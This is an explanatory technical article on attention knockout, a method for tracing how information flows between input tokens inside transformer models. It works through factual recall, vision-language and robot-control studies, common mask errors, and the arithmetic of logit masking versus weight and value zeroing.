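# Attention knockout: testing where a transformer combines two parts of its input

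## What attention knockout does, and the first experiment that used it

Attention knockout is a method for tracing how information moves inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. In chosen layers, the researcher stops information from passing directly from certain parts of the input to others, then reruns the model on the same input and measures how much the output changes. A large change indicates that the output depended on the blocked route. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to find out how a language model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which requires combining a name with a question about it. The same problem arises whenever a model has to combine two inputs, such as a photograph and a question about it.

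### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and keeps its own vector throughout. The network is a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer adds something to each token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It is also called the token's state.

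Two components make the additions in each layer:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). The MLP multiplies a token's state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this for each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

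After the last layer, the model converts the state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "Beats Music is owned by", it must therefore predict "Apple" from the state of "by". The word itself doesn't indicate who owns a music service, so any information about Beats Music that the model uses must have moved to that position from earlier in the sentence.

### The attention formula and the causal mask

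Attention multiplies each token's state by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query is used when the token reads from other tokens, the key is used when other tokens read from it, and the value is the content they read. To decide how much token $r$ reads from token $c$, the model multiplies the query of $r$ by the key of $c$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector, to keep the scores from growing with $d_k$. The resulting score is called a logit.

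A function called softmax turns a row of logits into positive weights that sum to one: it raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The reading token then receives the average of the value vectors, weighted in these proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

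$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The softmax produces a square table of weights, the attention matrix, with one row and one column per token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading it row by row, because row $r$ lists how much token $r$ takes from each of the others.

The remaining term, $M$, is the mask. $M_{rc}$ is zero if token $r$ may read token $c$ and minus infinity if it may not. Because $e$ to the power of minus infinity is zero, a forbidden cell gets a weight of exactly zero. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if a token could read the one after it, so they set $M_{rc}$ to minus infinity whenever $c$ comes after $r$. This is the causal mask, and it dates back to the original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues,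 2017). If each word of "Beats Music is owned by" counts as one token, "Beats" can read only itself, "by" can read all five tokens, and 15 of the 25 cells stay open.

Real models run several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own three matrices. This is called multi-head attention. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. The outputs of all heads add up to the single contribution $a_i^{\ell}$.

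Attention knockout needs no new machinery beyond this. The researcher picks the reading tokens, whose queries are to find some keys missing, and the source tokens, which the reading tokens may no longer read. In the chosen layers, and in every head, the researcher writes minus infinity into the cells of $M$ where a reading token's row crosses a source token's column. Each open cell is an edge, one permitted reading from one token to another in one layer, and the extra entries cut it. The model's parameters and its input stay as they were. (A close relative, value zeroing, leaves the attention weights alone and sets the source token's value vector to zero.)

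### Why cutting an edge is a test

As Jurafsky and Martin point out, attention is the only component of a standard transformer that takes in information from other tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. Anything in the state of "by" that concerns Beats Music must therefore have crossed at least one attention edge, so a researcher can block that information at a known place by cutting edges.

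An attention weight gives only the proportion in which a token takes up a value vector, and the rest of the computation may not use what the token receives. Looking for large weights in the attention matrix is simpler than knockout, but it can therefore mislead. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process video with sound, found that the allocation of attention does not reliably reveal the flow of information, and used knockout for that reason.

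A cut changes much less than deleting words from the prompt does. When a cut stops "by" from attending to "Beats" and "Music", the words "is" and "owned" can still attend to them, and "by" keeps any information it received in the layers below the cut. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the model doesn't need that direct route in those layers, because the information may also arrive through other tokens or other layers.

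The argument also fails for architectures that do not keep a separate edge for each pair of tokens. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model used in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), contains Gated DeltaNet blocks, which fold all past tokens into one shared state, so the study could not remove individual edges in those blocks. Mamba models also lack softmax attention, but *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) worked around this by rewriting their central operation as a matrix with one entry per pair of tokens and setting the chosen entries to zero.

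### What it means to combine two streams

In knockout experiments, a stream is a section of the input that the researcher treats as a unit, such as all the image tokens or all the question tokens. This is different from the residual stream. A model has combined two streams when some token's state depends on both, so that changing either the image or the question would change that state.

In a literal sense, a transformer combines the parts of its input in the first layer. Softmax gives every permitted attention edge a weight above zero, so after one layer each token's state depends at least slightly on every token before it. The experiments measure the output because they are meant to find the dependence that the answer relies on.

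Suppose a model receives an image, then a question, and answers at the final position. It could combine the two at the question tokens, which come after the image and can attend to it. A word like "dog" could pick up information about the dog in the image, and the final position would then need to attend only to the question tokens. Alternatively, the question tokens could carry information only about the question, and the model would combine image and question only at the final position, which attends to both. Cutting attention in all layers would distinguish these two pure cases as follows.

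| Cut | Combining at the question tokens | Combining only at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens stop reading the image | answer suffers | answer holds |
| Final position stops reading the image | answer holds | answer suffers |
| Final position stops reading the question | answer suffers | answer suffers |

Real models can mix the two. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues made cuts of this kind in four models of the LLaVA series, which answer questions about pictures. They found mainly the pattern in the middle column, in which image information entered the question tokens in the lower and middle layers and the combined result moved to the final position in higher layers. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) applies the same three cuts to models that listen to audio, with the sound in place of the image.

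The attention mask determines which stream's tokens can combine the two inputs. In the robot model that *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines, image tokens can attend to the instruction. The instruction can therefore reach the tokens that encode the robot's movements either directly or through the image tokens, and the study blocks each route in turn.

### The experiment of 2023

Geva and colleagues worked with text alone, and their two streams were the subject and the relation in a factual statement. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the remaining words express the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute, "Apple". They took the statements from CounterFact, a collection of such facts, and tested each model only on statements it completed correctly, using 1,209 for GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion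 parameters).

The reading token was the last one, from which the model predicts the attribute. In separate runs, Geva and colleagues blocked it from reading the subject tokens, the other tokens before it, or itself. They applied each block across a window of neighbouring layers, nine for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could pass through in the next. They moved the window through the network and recorded how far the probability of the predicted attribute fell at each position, relative to its value without any block. In the five-word example, blocking the subject tokens cuts two edges per layer ("by" to "Beats" and "by" to "Music"), or 18 in a full window of nine layers.

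Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens in lower layers cut it by 35 to 45%. The last position therefore took in the relation first and the subject afterwards. This order held whether a statement opened with the subject or mentioned it later, which suggests that it isn't a by-product of English word order.

The 60% is partly an effect of position. GPT-style models depend heavily on attending to the first token of the input, whatever it is, and many of the statements begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop in probability from blocking the subject was 40%. The effect of blocking the relation shrank proportionally more, from about 20% to under 5% in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J. The peaks stayed in the same place, so the finding about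 where the information travels is more robust than the percentages.

The rest of the work examined what information passes along an edge, which a knockout does not show. The last token of the subject mattered most. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if the final position could still attend to that one subject token, and typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability if it could not. Geva and colleagues translated that token's state into the 50 vocabulary tokens it most resembled. In the upper layers, close to half of these were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of these related words came from the early MLPs. Setting the MLPs' outputs to zero over ten layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

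The last step was to examine what attention adds to the final position. In 68.2% of the statements, the model's answer was already the top-ranked word in what attention added at one or more layers of GPT-2 XL. With the subject blocked, this fell to 30.2%. Together, the results suggest a process with three stages: early layers add facts about the subject to its last token, the relation moves to the final position, and attention there picks out the one fact that matches the relation.

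The name and relation therefore combine at the final position. However, the experiment cut only edges into that position, so it did not test whether earlier tokens had already taken in information about the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "owned" follows the name and could have absorbed some of this information, so the drop from blocking the non-subject tokens may include some lost information about the subject. Statements that name the subject later reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, since "The headquarter of WWE is in" still has two words after the name.

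### Where information is and where it travels

An older method, causal tracing, seems to answer the same question. Meng and colleagues published it in 2022, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. The model first runs on the intact sentence. In another run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's vectors, which spoils the answer, and then restores a single internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the intact run. The researcher measures how much this restoration raises the probability of the right answer compared with noise alone. A large rise means the restored state holds enough information about the subject to bring the answer back.

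Geva and colleagues distinguish causal tracing, which finds where information is located, from knockout, which finds where it propagates and leaves the input intact. For example, the state of "Music" might already contain "Apple" at layer 15, but attention might not carry that information to "by" until layer 30. Restoring the state at layer 15 would recover the answer, so tracing would identify that layer. Knockout would identify the edge between "Music" and "by" at layer 30, and cutting the same edge at layer 15 would do no harm. The two methods can therefore identify different layers without contradicting each other.

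### What has held up since

The percentages above come from old models: GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the broad picture canonical, while noting later evidence that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. Endy and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and several Mamba models. Their main comparison used 672 facts that all the models in it completed correctly. In every model, information moved from the subject to the final position in late layers. GPT-2 also drew on the relation in early layers, but the Mamba models depended on it only in later layers.

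Later results have been less consistent with the account of how the subject gets its facts. Choe and colleagues switched off whole attention or MLP components at the subject's last token and found that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more than the MLPs, the reverse of the GPT-2 result.

The route also depends on the task. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* reports a knockout on *Qwen2.5-1.5B* in which the prompt stated the fact, a dog's name, and the model had only to repeat it. Blocking attention from the answer position to the subject, the word "dog" in the question, caused no loss in any window of layers. Blocking attention from the answer position to the name removed 59% of what the model had gained from having the fact in the prompt, but only when the block was in the last five layers. The 2023 route therefore applies to facts that a model recalls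 from its parameters, and a fact it has just read can take a different route.

Researchers now also use attention knockout on models that take in images, audio and video, and on models that control robots. For example, *Map the Flow* (2025) applies it to video models, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) applies it to models that control robots.

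## Choosing which tokens to separate, and in which direction

Before blocking any attention, the researcher has to assign every input token to a group and decide which groups will stop attending to which others. A block between two groups doesn't stop other tokens from attending to both, so any token the researcher forgets to assign can carry information around the block.

### Dividing the input into groups

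Zhang and colleagues gave their models an image, a question such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and then the word "Assistant" with a colon, after which the model wrote its answer. The image enters as a series of tokens, each made from one small square of the picture. A person would see two streams here, but the model also receives tokens that belong to neither. Most inputs of this kind divide into some or all of these groups:

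| Group | Contents | Why it needs a separate group |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | standing instructions, usually at the start | if it comes before the image, it cannot read it |
| Image | tokens for the squares of the picture | one of the streams under test |
| Question | the words of the request | the other stream under test |
| Answer options | the alternatives on offer | the model may copy its answer from here |
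| Delimiters and template | markers, line breaks, words such as "Assistant" | they can collect information and pass it on |
| Last position | the final token of the prompt | the model predicts the start of its answer here |
| Generated tokens | the answer so far | they read the prompt and one another |

Some experiments need finer groups. Zhang and colleagues defined separate sets for the correct and incorrect options, and *Map the Flow* treated each video frame as a separate group to stop later frames from attending to earlier ones. The choice between the last two rows depends on the length of the answer. The model predicts a one-word answer only at the last position. For a longer answer, it makes most of its predictions at the generated tokens, so blocking only the last position would affect only the first prediction.

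Delimiters and template words are easy to overlook, but those that come after the image and the question can attend to both. Suppose a researcher stops the final colon from attending to the question. The word "Assistant" can still attend to the question in one layer, and the colon can attend to "Assistant" in the next, so information from the question can still reach the colon. Zhang and colleagues define sets for the image, the question and the options, but these definitions alone do not settle whether "Assistant" counts as part of the question. Including it closes this route, but a drop in performance then no longer shows that the words of the question were responsible. It is safest to run the experiment both ways.

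### Four routes for an image followed by a question

For an image followed by a question and a one-word answer, a fourth cut joins the three compared earlier:

| Route to cut | What a drop in the answer's probability indicates |
|---|---|
| Image to question | the question tokens take in image information that the answer needs |
| Question to last position | the last position needs something that the question tokens hold |
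| Image to last position | the last position takes information directly from the image |
| Last position to itself | attention reuses something that the last position already holds |

A drop after cutting the second route is ambiguous, because the question tokens may carry only the question or image information as well. The first cut helps distinguish these two cases.

The fourth cut removes less than its name suggests, because the residual stream still carries the last position's state from layer to layer. That position loses only the copy of its own value vector that attention would have added.

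### How the choice of edges changed the answer

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked the vision-language model InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. They sorted the tokens into image tokens, generated tokens and query tokens, which are the text of the request ("describe the image") and are unrelated to the query vectors of attention. The query tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the generated tokens' attention, which is odd because the request was the same for every photograph.

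Kaduri and colleagues then made three cuts. One stopped the generated tokens from attending to the image, another stopped the query tokens from attending to it, and the last did both. A language model listed the objects in the original description and in the altered one, and the two lists were compared using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision, the share of objects in the altered description that also appear in the original, with recall, the share of objects in the original that remain in the altered one. For a photograph of a cat in a bathroom sink, one altered description kept the cat and the sink but lost the faucet, the toothpaste and three other objects. Its precision was 1, its recall 2/7 and its F1 0.44. Even harmless cuts scored only about 0.8, because the language model did not match objects consistently.

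When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 averaged 0.4. The output still named the main objects, although only the first token was generated with direct access to the image. It lost some details and invented others, such as describing a Marine's white cap as black. When the query tokens could not attend to the image, F1 was zero. In the published examples, the output was either an apology for having no access to images or "I'm sorry" repeated.

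Both runs blocked the same source tokens in the same layers and differed only in the reading tokens, but a researcher who had tried just one would have drawn a different conclusion depending on which it was. The first run alone suggests that direct reading of the image supplies about half of the description, while the second alone suggests that everything depends on the request.

Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the query tokens hold a compressed description of the whole image. The 0.4 supports this, because information about those objects must have reached the output through the query tokens. The zero is weaker evidence. The generated tokens could still read every image token in that run, but the model predicts the first word of its answer at the end of the prompt. If the block covered that position too, the model started its answer with no sign that an image was present, and once it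 had begun to apologise, it was likely to continue. The query tokens may therefore have been essential mainly for showing that there was an image to describe. Starting the answer with "The image shows" and letting the model continue under the same block would help separate the two explanations.

Another of their experiments suggests that the compressed description lacks detail. They took what the model had stored while describing an image, deleted parts of it, and asked new yes/no questions about the image. The model averaged 85% correct with the full image and 61% with the query tokens alone, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised the 61% to 81%.

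The same experiment shows why the makeup of a group matters. Kaduri and colleagues count 60 tokens for the query alone, far more than the three words "describe the image" would need, so most of the group is probably template text. The knockout shows that the group carries image information, but not whether that information is in the words of the request or in the formatting around them.

Kaduri and colleagues also restored the blocked edges in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. F1 rose to between 0.75 and 0.81 for all three cuts, close to the 0.8 measured with a harmless cut. One of the three still stopped both the query tokens and the generated tokens from reading the image in all other layers. The model can therefore get nearly all it needs from the image in layers 20 to 40.

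### Why the order of the input matters

A knockout can only remove an edge that exists, so under causal attention the order of the input determines which hypotheses a researcher can test. If the image comes first, a researcher can test whether the word "door" collects information about the door in the picture, but not whether the image tokens single out the door because the question mentions it, since image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them. If the question comes first, only the second hypothesis can be tested.

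Placing the question both before and after the image would allow attention in both directions between them. But the model may process this new input differently, especially if its training data nearly always used one order. Each order therefore needs its own experiment.

Some models use bidirectional attention within the prompt, which lets each prompt token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. With two image tokens followed by two words, a causal model has four edges between the streams, all from a word to an image token, while a bidirectional model has eight, four in each direction. If the researcher blocks only the four that let words attend to the image, the image tokens can still attend to the words, and the two streams can combine there. The researcher has to block both directions to keep the streams apart, and also block each direction alone to find out which one mattered.

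### Blocking while the model reads and while it answers

*VLA-Trace* had to deal with both kinds of attention. It compared two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens read each other freely. OpenVLA is causal and receives the image first. The study sorted the tokens of both models into four groups:

- visual tokens, which for π0.5 came from two cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist
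- the words of the task instruction
- structural tokens, such as line breaks, the marker that opens the text, and the template words "In:" and "Out:" in OpenVLA's prompt
- action tokens, from which the model produces movements

It also separated two stages of the computation. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values of its tokens. During generation, it produces action tokens, which attend to the stored keys and values. A block during prefill changes the stored information, whereas a block during generation only limits which parts of it the action tokens can use.

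During prefill, *VLA-Trace* cut the edges between images and instruction in both directions for π0.5, and removed access to the image for OpenVLA. During generation, it stopped the action tokens from reading either the text or the images. The robots performed simulated tasks from LIBERO. LIBERO-10 contains long tasks with several steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, and LIBERO-Goal tests whether the robot pursues the goal it is given. The table shows the success rate over 200 attempts per case, with the cuts applied in all layers.

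| Cut | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
| Prefill block | 0.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions stop reading text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions stop reading images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Prefill block, and actions stop reading text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 did as well as usual when its action tokens could not read the text, but its success rate fell to 11.5% under the prefill block, which stopped images and instruction from reading each other. The instruction probably reaches the image tokens during prefill, and the action tokens then read it from them. Without the second result, the first would suggest that the robot ignores its instructions. *VLA-Trace* concludes that π0.5 depends mainly on the route from images to actions and that this limits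 the role of language, but the LIBERO-Goal figures suggest that the image tokens carry some of the language.

OpenVLA shows roughly the opposite pattern. It failed completely when its action tokens could not read the prompt text, but kept some of its ability when they could not read the images. On LIBERO-Spatial, which tests spatial reasoning, it still succeeded in 44% of attempts, down from 75.5%. Since the prefill block also reduced success to zero, the prompt tokens seem to collect visual information and pass it to the action tokens. When the image comes first, a causal model can combine the two inputs in its prompt tokens but not in its image tokens.

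π0.5's results on LIBERO-10 are hard to explain. The prefill block alone reduced success to zero, but adding a second cut, between actions and text, raised it to 71.5%. The second cut cannot supply missing information, but it could help if the instruction tokens, having never read the image, held something that misled the action tokens. However, the second cut barely changed success on LIBERO-Goal and reduced it on the other two sets of tasks, in one case from 71.5% to 46%. Without a replication, neither LIBERO-10 figure is good evidence about the route.

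The structural tokens may also account for part of the results. Stopping the action tokens from reading text lowered π0.5's performance by about 14 percentage points, averaged over the four sets of tasks. *VLA-Trace* also reports that removing access to the instruction tokens alone lowered it by only 1.3 points. The two figures are compatible if the larger cut also covered the structural tokens, in which case most of the loss came from a line break and an opening marker. Structural tokens could also affect the results of the prefill block. A line break would still connect the images and the instruction after the researcher cut every direct edge between them, if it can read both and both can read it.

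### Rows, columns and the word "source"

Different papers use the same words for opposite ends of an edge. Geva and colleagues call the reading token the source and the token it reads the target. *Map the Flow*, Zhang and colleagues, and Kaduri and colleagues use "source" for the token that supplies the information, which is now the more common usage. "Attention from A to B" is also used in both directions. In *VLA-Trace* it means that A reads B, but when Kaduri and colleagues write of attention from image tokens to query tokens, the query tokens read the image tokens.

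The formulas can also be misleading. Geva and colleagues put reading tokens in the rows of the mask and the tokens they read in the columns, but introduce the cut with the condition $r \leq c$, where $r$ is the row and $c$ the column. The causal mask already blocks every edge that meets this condition, except those from a token to itself. Their experiments stop the last position from reading earlier ones, which requires $c \leq r$.

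A more serious slip appears in the work of Zhang and colleagues, both in the preprint of 2024 and in the version published in 2025. Their mask, with $S$ for the source positions and $T$ for the target positions, is

$$M_{s,t} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t > s, \text{ or if } s \in S \text{ and } t \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition is the causal mask, which closes a cell when $t$ comes after $s$, so $s$ must be the row, or reading token. The second condition also puts the source positions, such as the image, in the rows. If the image comes before the question, $t$ is later than $s$ in every such pair, and the causal mask has already closed the cell.

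A sequence of two image tokens followed by two question tokens makes this visible. The matrix on the left is the ordinary causal mask. The one on the right also stops the question from reading the image, by closing the four cells in the lower left corner:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ -\infty & -\infty & 0 & -\infty \\ -\infty & -\infty & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

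The printed formula instead puts minus infinity in the four cells in the upper right corner. They already contain minus infinity, so the matrix stays as shown on the left and the model's output doesn't change.

The sentence after the formula gives the intended direction, in which target positions stop attending to source positions. The experiments must have followed the sentence, because the formula could not have produced the drops that Zhang and colleagues measured when they cut the question off from the image. The formula works as printed for only one of the four routes, the last position to itself, where row and column coincide. *Map the Flow* makes the same transposition. It has no separate formula for the knockout, but its description puts minus infinity at position $(s,t)$, where $s$ is the source and $t$ is the target. Kaduri and colleagues use the correct order and close a cell when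 its column is in the source set and its row is in the target set.

The transposed mask has no effect in any layer of a causal model, so a researcher who uses it may conclude that the model doesn't use the route. In a bidirectional model, the upper right corner is open, so the transposed mask stops the image from reading the question. The output may well change, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Counting the open cells before and after the cut exposes the error only in a causal model, where the correct mask reduces them from ten to six and the transposed mask leaves all ten open. In a bidirectional model, both masks close four cells, so the researcher has to check which ones.

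## Two ways to cut an edge, and the arithmetic of each

A researcher can block the chosen cells of the attention matrix either before or after the softmax. Logit masking, the method described so far, puts minus infinity into the mask at those cells, so the softmax computes weights only for the remaining edges. Weight zeroing sets the weights of the blocked edges to zero after the softmax has run as usual. With either method, the reading token takes in nothing from the blocked source tokens. Logit masking redistributes the attention those tokens would have received among the other tokens, while weight zeroing discards it.

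### One query in one head

In this example, the sequence has a start token, two image tokens and one text token. The text token comes last, so it can attend to all four tokens, including itself. The table gives its attention weights in one head and each token's value vector, reduced to a single number.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
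| Image 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Text | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, 1.3.

Suppose the researcher wants to stop the text token from attending to the image. Let $B$ be the set of blocked tokens, $K$ the set of kept ones, $a_j$ the attention weight on token $j$, and $v_j$ its value. The arithmetic depends on only three quantities: the total attention $m$ on the blocked tokens, the weighted mean $v_B$ of their values, and the weighted mean $v_K$ of the kept values.

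$$m = \sum_{j \in B} a_j \qquad v_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in B} a_j v_j \qquad v_K = \frac{1}{1-m}\sum_{j \in K} a_j v_j$$

The output before any cut is

$$m\,v_B + (1-m)\,v_K$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.3, $v_B$ is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and $v_K$ is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. The two terms are 0.9 and 0.4, which again add up to 1.3.

Weight zeroing deletes the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the output becomes $(1-m)\,v_K$, a change of $-m\,v_B$. In the example, the output falls by 0.9, to 0.4.

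Logit masking takes one more step. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, a method for finding the image regions behind each word that a vision-language model generates, derive its effect from the softmax. Minus infinity turns the blocked exponentials into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Since the blocked tokens had supplied a share $m$ of the total by which the softmax divides, the new total is $1-m$ times the old one, and every kept weight grows by the same factor:

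$$a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1-m} \qquad \text{for every kept token } j$$

The kept weights sum to one again, so the output is $v_K$. Subtracting the original output gives a change of $m\,(v_K - v_B)$.

Exponentiated scores of 5, 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 10, would give the weights in the example. Without the image tokens, the total is 7, so the start token gets a weight of 5/7, or 0.714, and the text token gets 2/7, or 0.286. The output is 2/7 × 2, or about 0.571, which matches the formula.

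| Cut | Start | Image 1 | Image 2 | Text | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | |
| Weight zeroing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Logit masking | 0.714 | 0 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.571 | −0.729 |

The two results differ by $m\,v_K$, here 0.171. The whole difference comes from the text token, whose contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.571 under logit masking even though the researcher left its edge intact. Weight zeroing therefore only removes the image's contribution, while logit masking also scales up the contributions of the remaining tokens.

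### Which scheme changes the output more

The choice between these two formulas can change an experiment's result. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) used both to study how many tokens of its context a language model needs. They kept only the tokens with the highest weights at every query, head and layer, and discarded the rest. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to one could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed to stay within a given loss, by an amount that varied with the model and the tolerance.

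Their formulas imply that logit masking changes a head's output less than weight zeroing if $v_B$ is closer to $v_K$ than to zero, and more if $v_B$ is closer to zero. Logit masking has the smaller effect in the example because 3 is closer to 0.571 than to 0. If the text token's value were −2 instead of 2, the original output would be 0.5 and $v_K$ would be −0.571. Weight zeroing would still lower the output by 0.9, but logit masking would lower it by 1.071.

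The two methods also differ when all the values share a common component. Add 10 to each value in the example, and the original output rises to 11.3. Logit masking gives 10.571, so the change is still −0.729. Weight zeroing gives 7.4, a change of −3.9 instead of −0.9. The extra 3 is $m$ times the added 10, because total attention falls to 0.7 and the text token receives only 70% of the common component. That component is the same for every token, so it carries no information about the image. The shift doesn't affect the change under logit masking because the weights still sum to one. For the same reason, logit masking has no effect when $v_B$ equals $v_K$, however much attention the blocked tokens received.

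### Zeroing and then renormalising

A researcher can also zero the blocked weights after the softmax and then renormalise, dividing each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights. That sum is $1-m$, so each kept weight becomes $a_j/(1-m)$, as under logit masking. In the example, 0.5 and 0.2 divided by 0.7 give 0.714 and 0.286. The result therefore depends in principle on whether the kept weights are renormalised, not on whether the cut comes before or after the softmax.

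Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, prove a more general version for a model that learns which time series influence which others. Each pair of series has a gate between 0 and 1, and the model adds the logarithm of the gate to the logit. This is equivalent to multiplying the attention weight by the gate and renormalising the row. A hard cut is the limiting case, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the gate approaches zero. They treat multiplying by the gate without renormalising as a separate operation, and when they trained the model that way, its score for recovering the true links in one benchmark fell from 0.99 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. We can infer little from this about cutting edges in a finished model, but it confirms that the two operations are not interchangeable.

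The choice of whether to renormalise predates attention knockout. To prevent overfitting, *DropAttention* (2019) removed attention weights at random during training and renormalised the rest. Ordinary dropout instead divides the surviving weights by a fixed number, which doesn't guarantee that they sum to one. Renormalising worked better on text classification and made training steadier.

Papers often describe one scheme and use the other. Geva and colleagues write of "zeroing-out" attention edges, but their formula puts minus infinity into the mask. Wahba and colleagues describe knockout as setting attention weights to zero, but they do it by setting the logits to minus infinity. The blocked weights do become zero in both cases, but a reader who followed only the words would zero them after the softmax, leave the other weights unchanged, and get 0.4 where the formula gives 0.571.

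*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a model that solves problems about networks, using a mask to restrict which nodes' tokens can read each other. The paper says that it writes the mask as a multiplication outside the softmax to simplify the presentation, but that the experiments use minus infinity inside it. An appendix shows that the two agree after renormalisation, though its last step contains a slip: it multiplies the logits themselves by zero. A logit of zero does not close an edge, since $e^0 = 1$. In the example, zeroing the image logits would make the exponentials 5, 1, 1 and 2, so the image would keep 2/9 of the attention, or 22%, and the output would be 1.0. The second image token, whose logit was already zero, would gain a little weight.

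### Value zeroing

The second way to cut an edge leaves the attention weights alone and changes the value vectors they multiply. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token contributes to another within a layer. To score the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output for $i$, and measures the cosine distance between the new output and the original. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two vectors, not their lengths. The score includes the effect of the MLP because the outputs are compared at the end of the layer.

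They left the queries and keys unchanged to keep the attention weights fixed. The simplest way to exclude a token would be to remove its vector from the layer's input, but the layer also computes queries and keys from that input, so the attention weights would change. The comparison would then mix the loss of the token's content with the effect of a new attention pattern. Logit masking has part of this problem too, because it enlarges the kept weights, although it preserves the proportions between them.

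Mohebbi and colleagues tested the score on BERT and two similar language models, using sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "Jeffrey has not passed these museums", for example, "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". With "these" hidden, a good score should identify "museums" as the main contributor to that position. Value zeroing did this better than the other methods they compared layer by layer, whereas raw attention weights did worse than random scores. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) uses the same definition to score how much each token contributes to a translation.

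Value zeroing and weight zeroing have the same effect on a given reading token. A token contributes its weight times its value, which is zero if either factor is. The kept terms don't change, so the output is $(1-m)\,v_K$, or 0.4 in the example.

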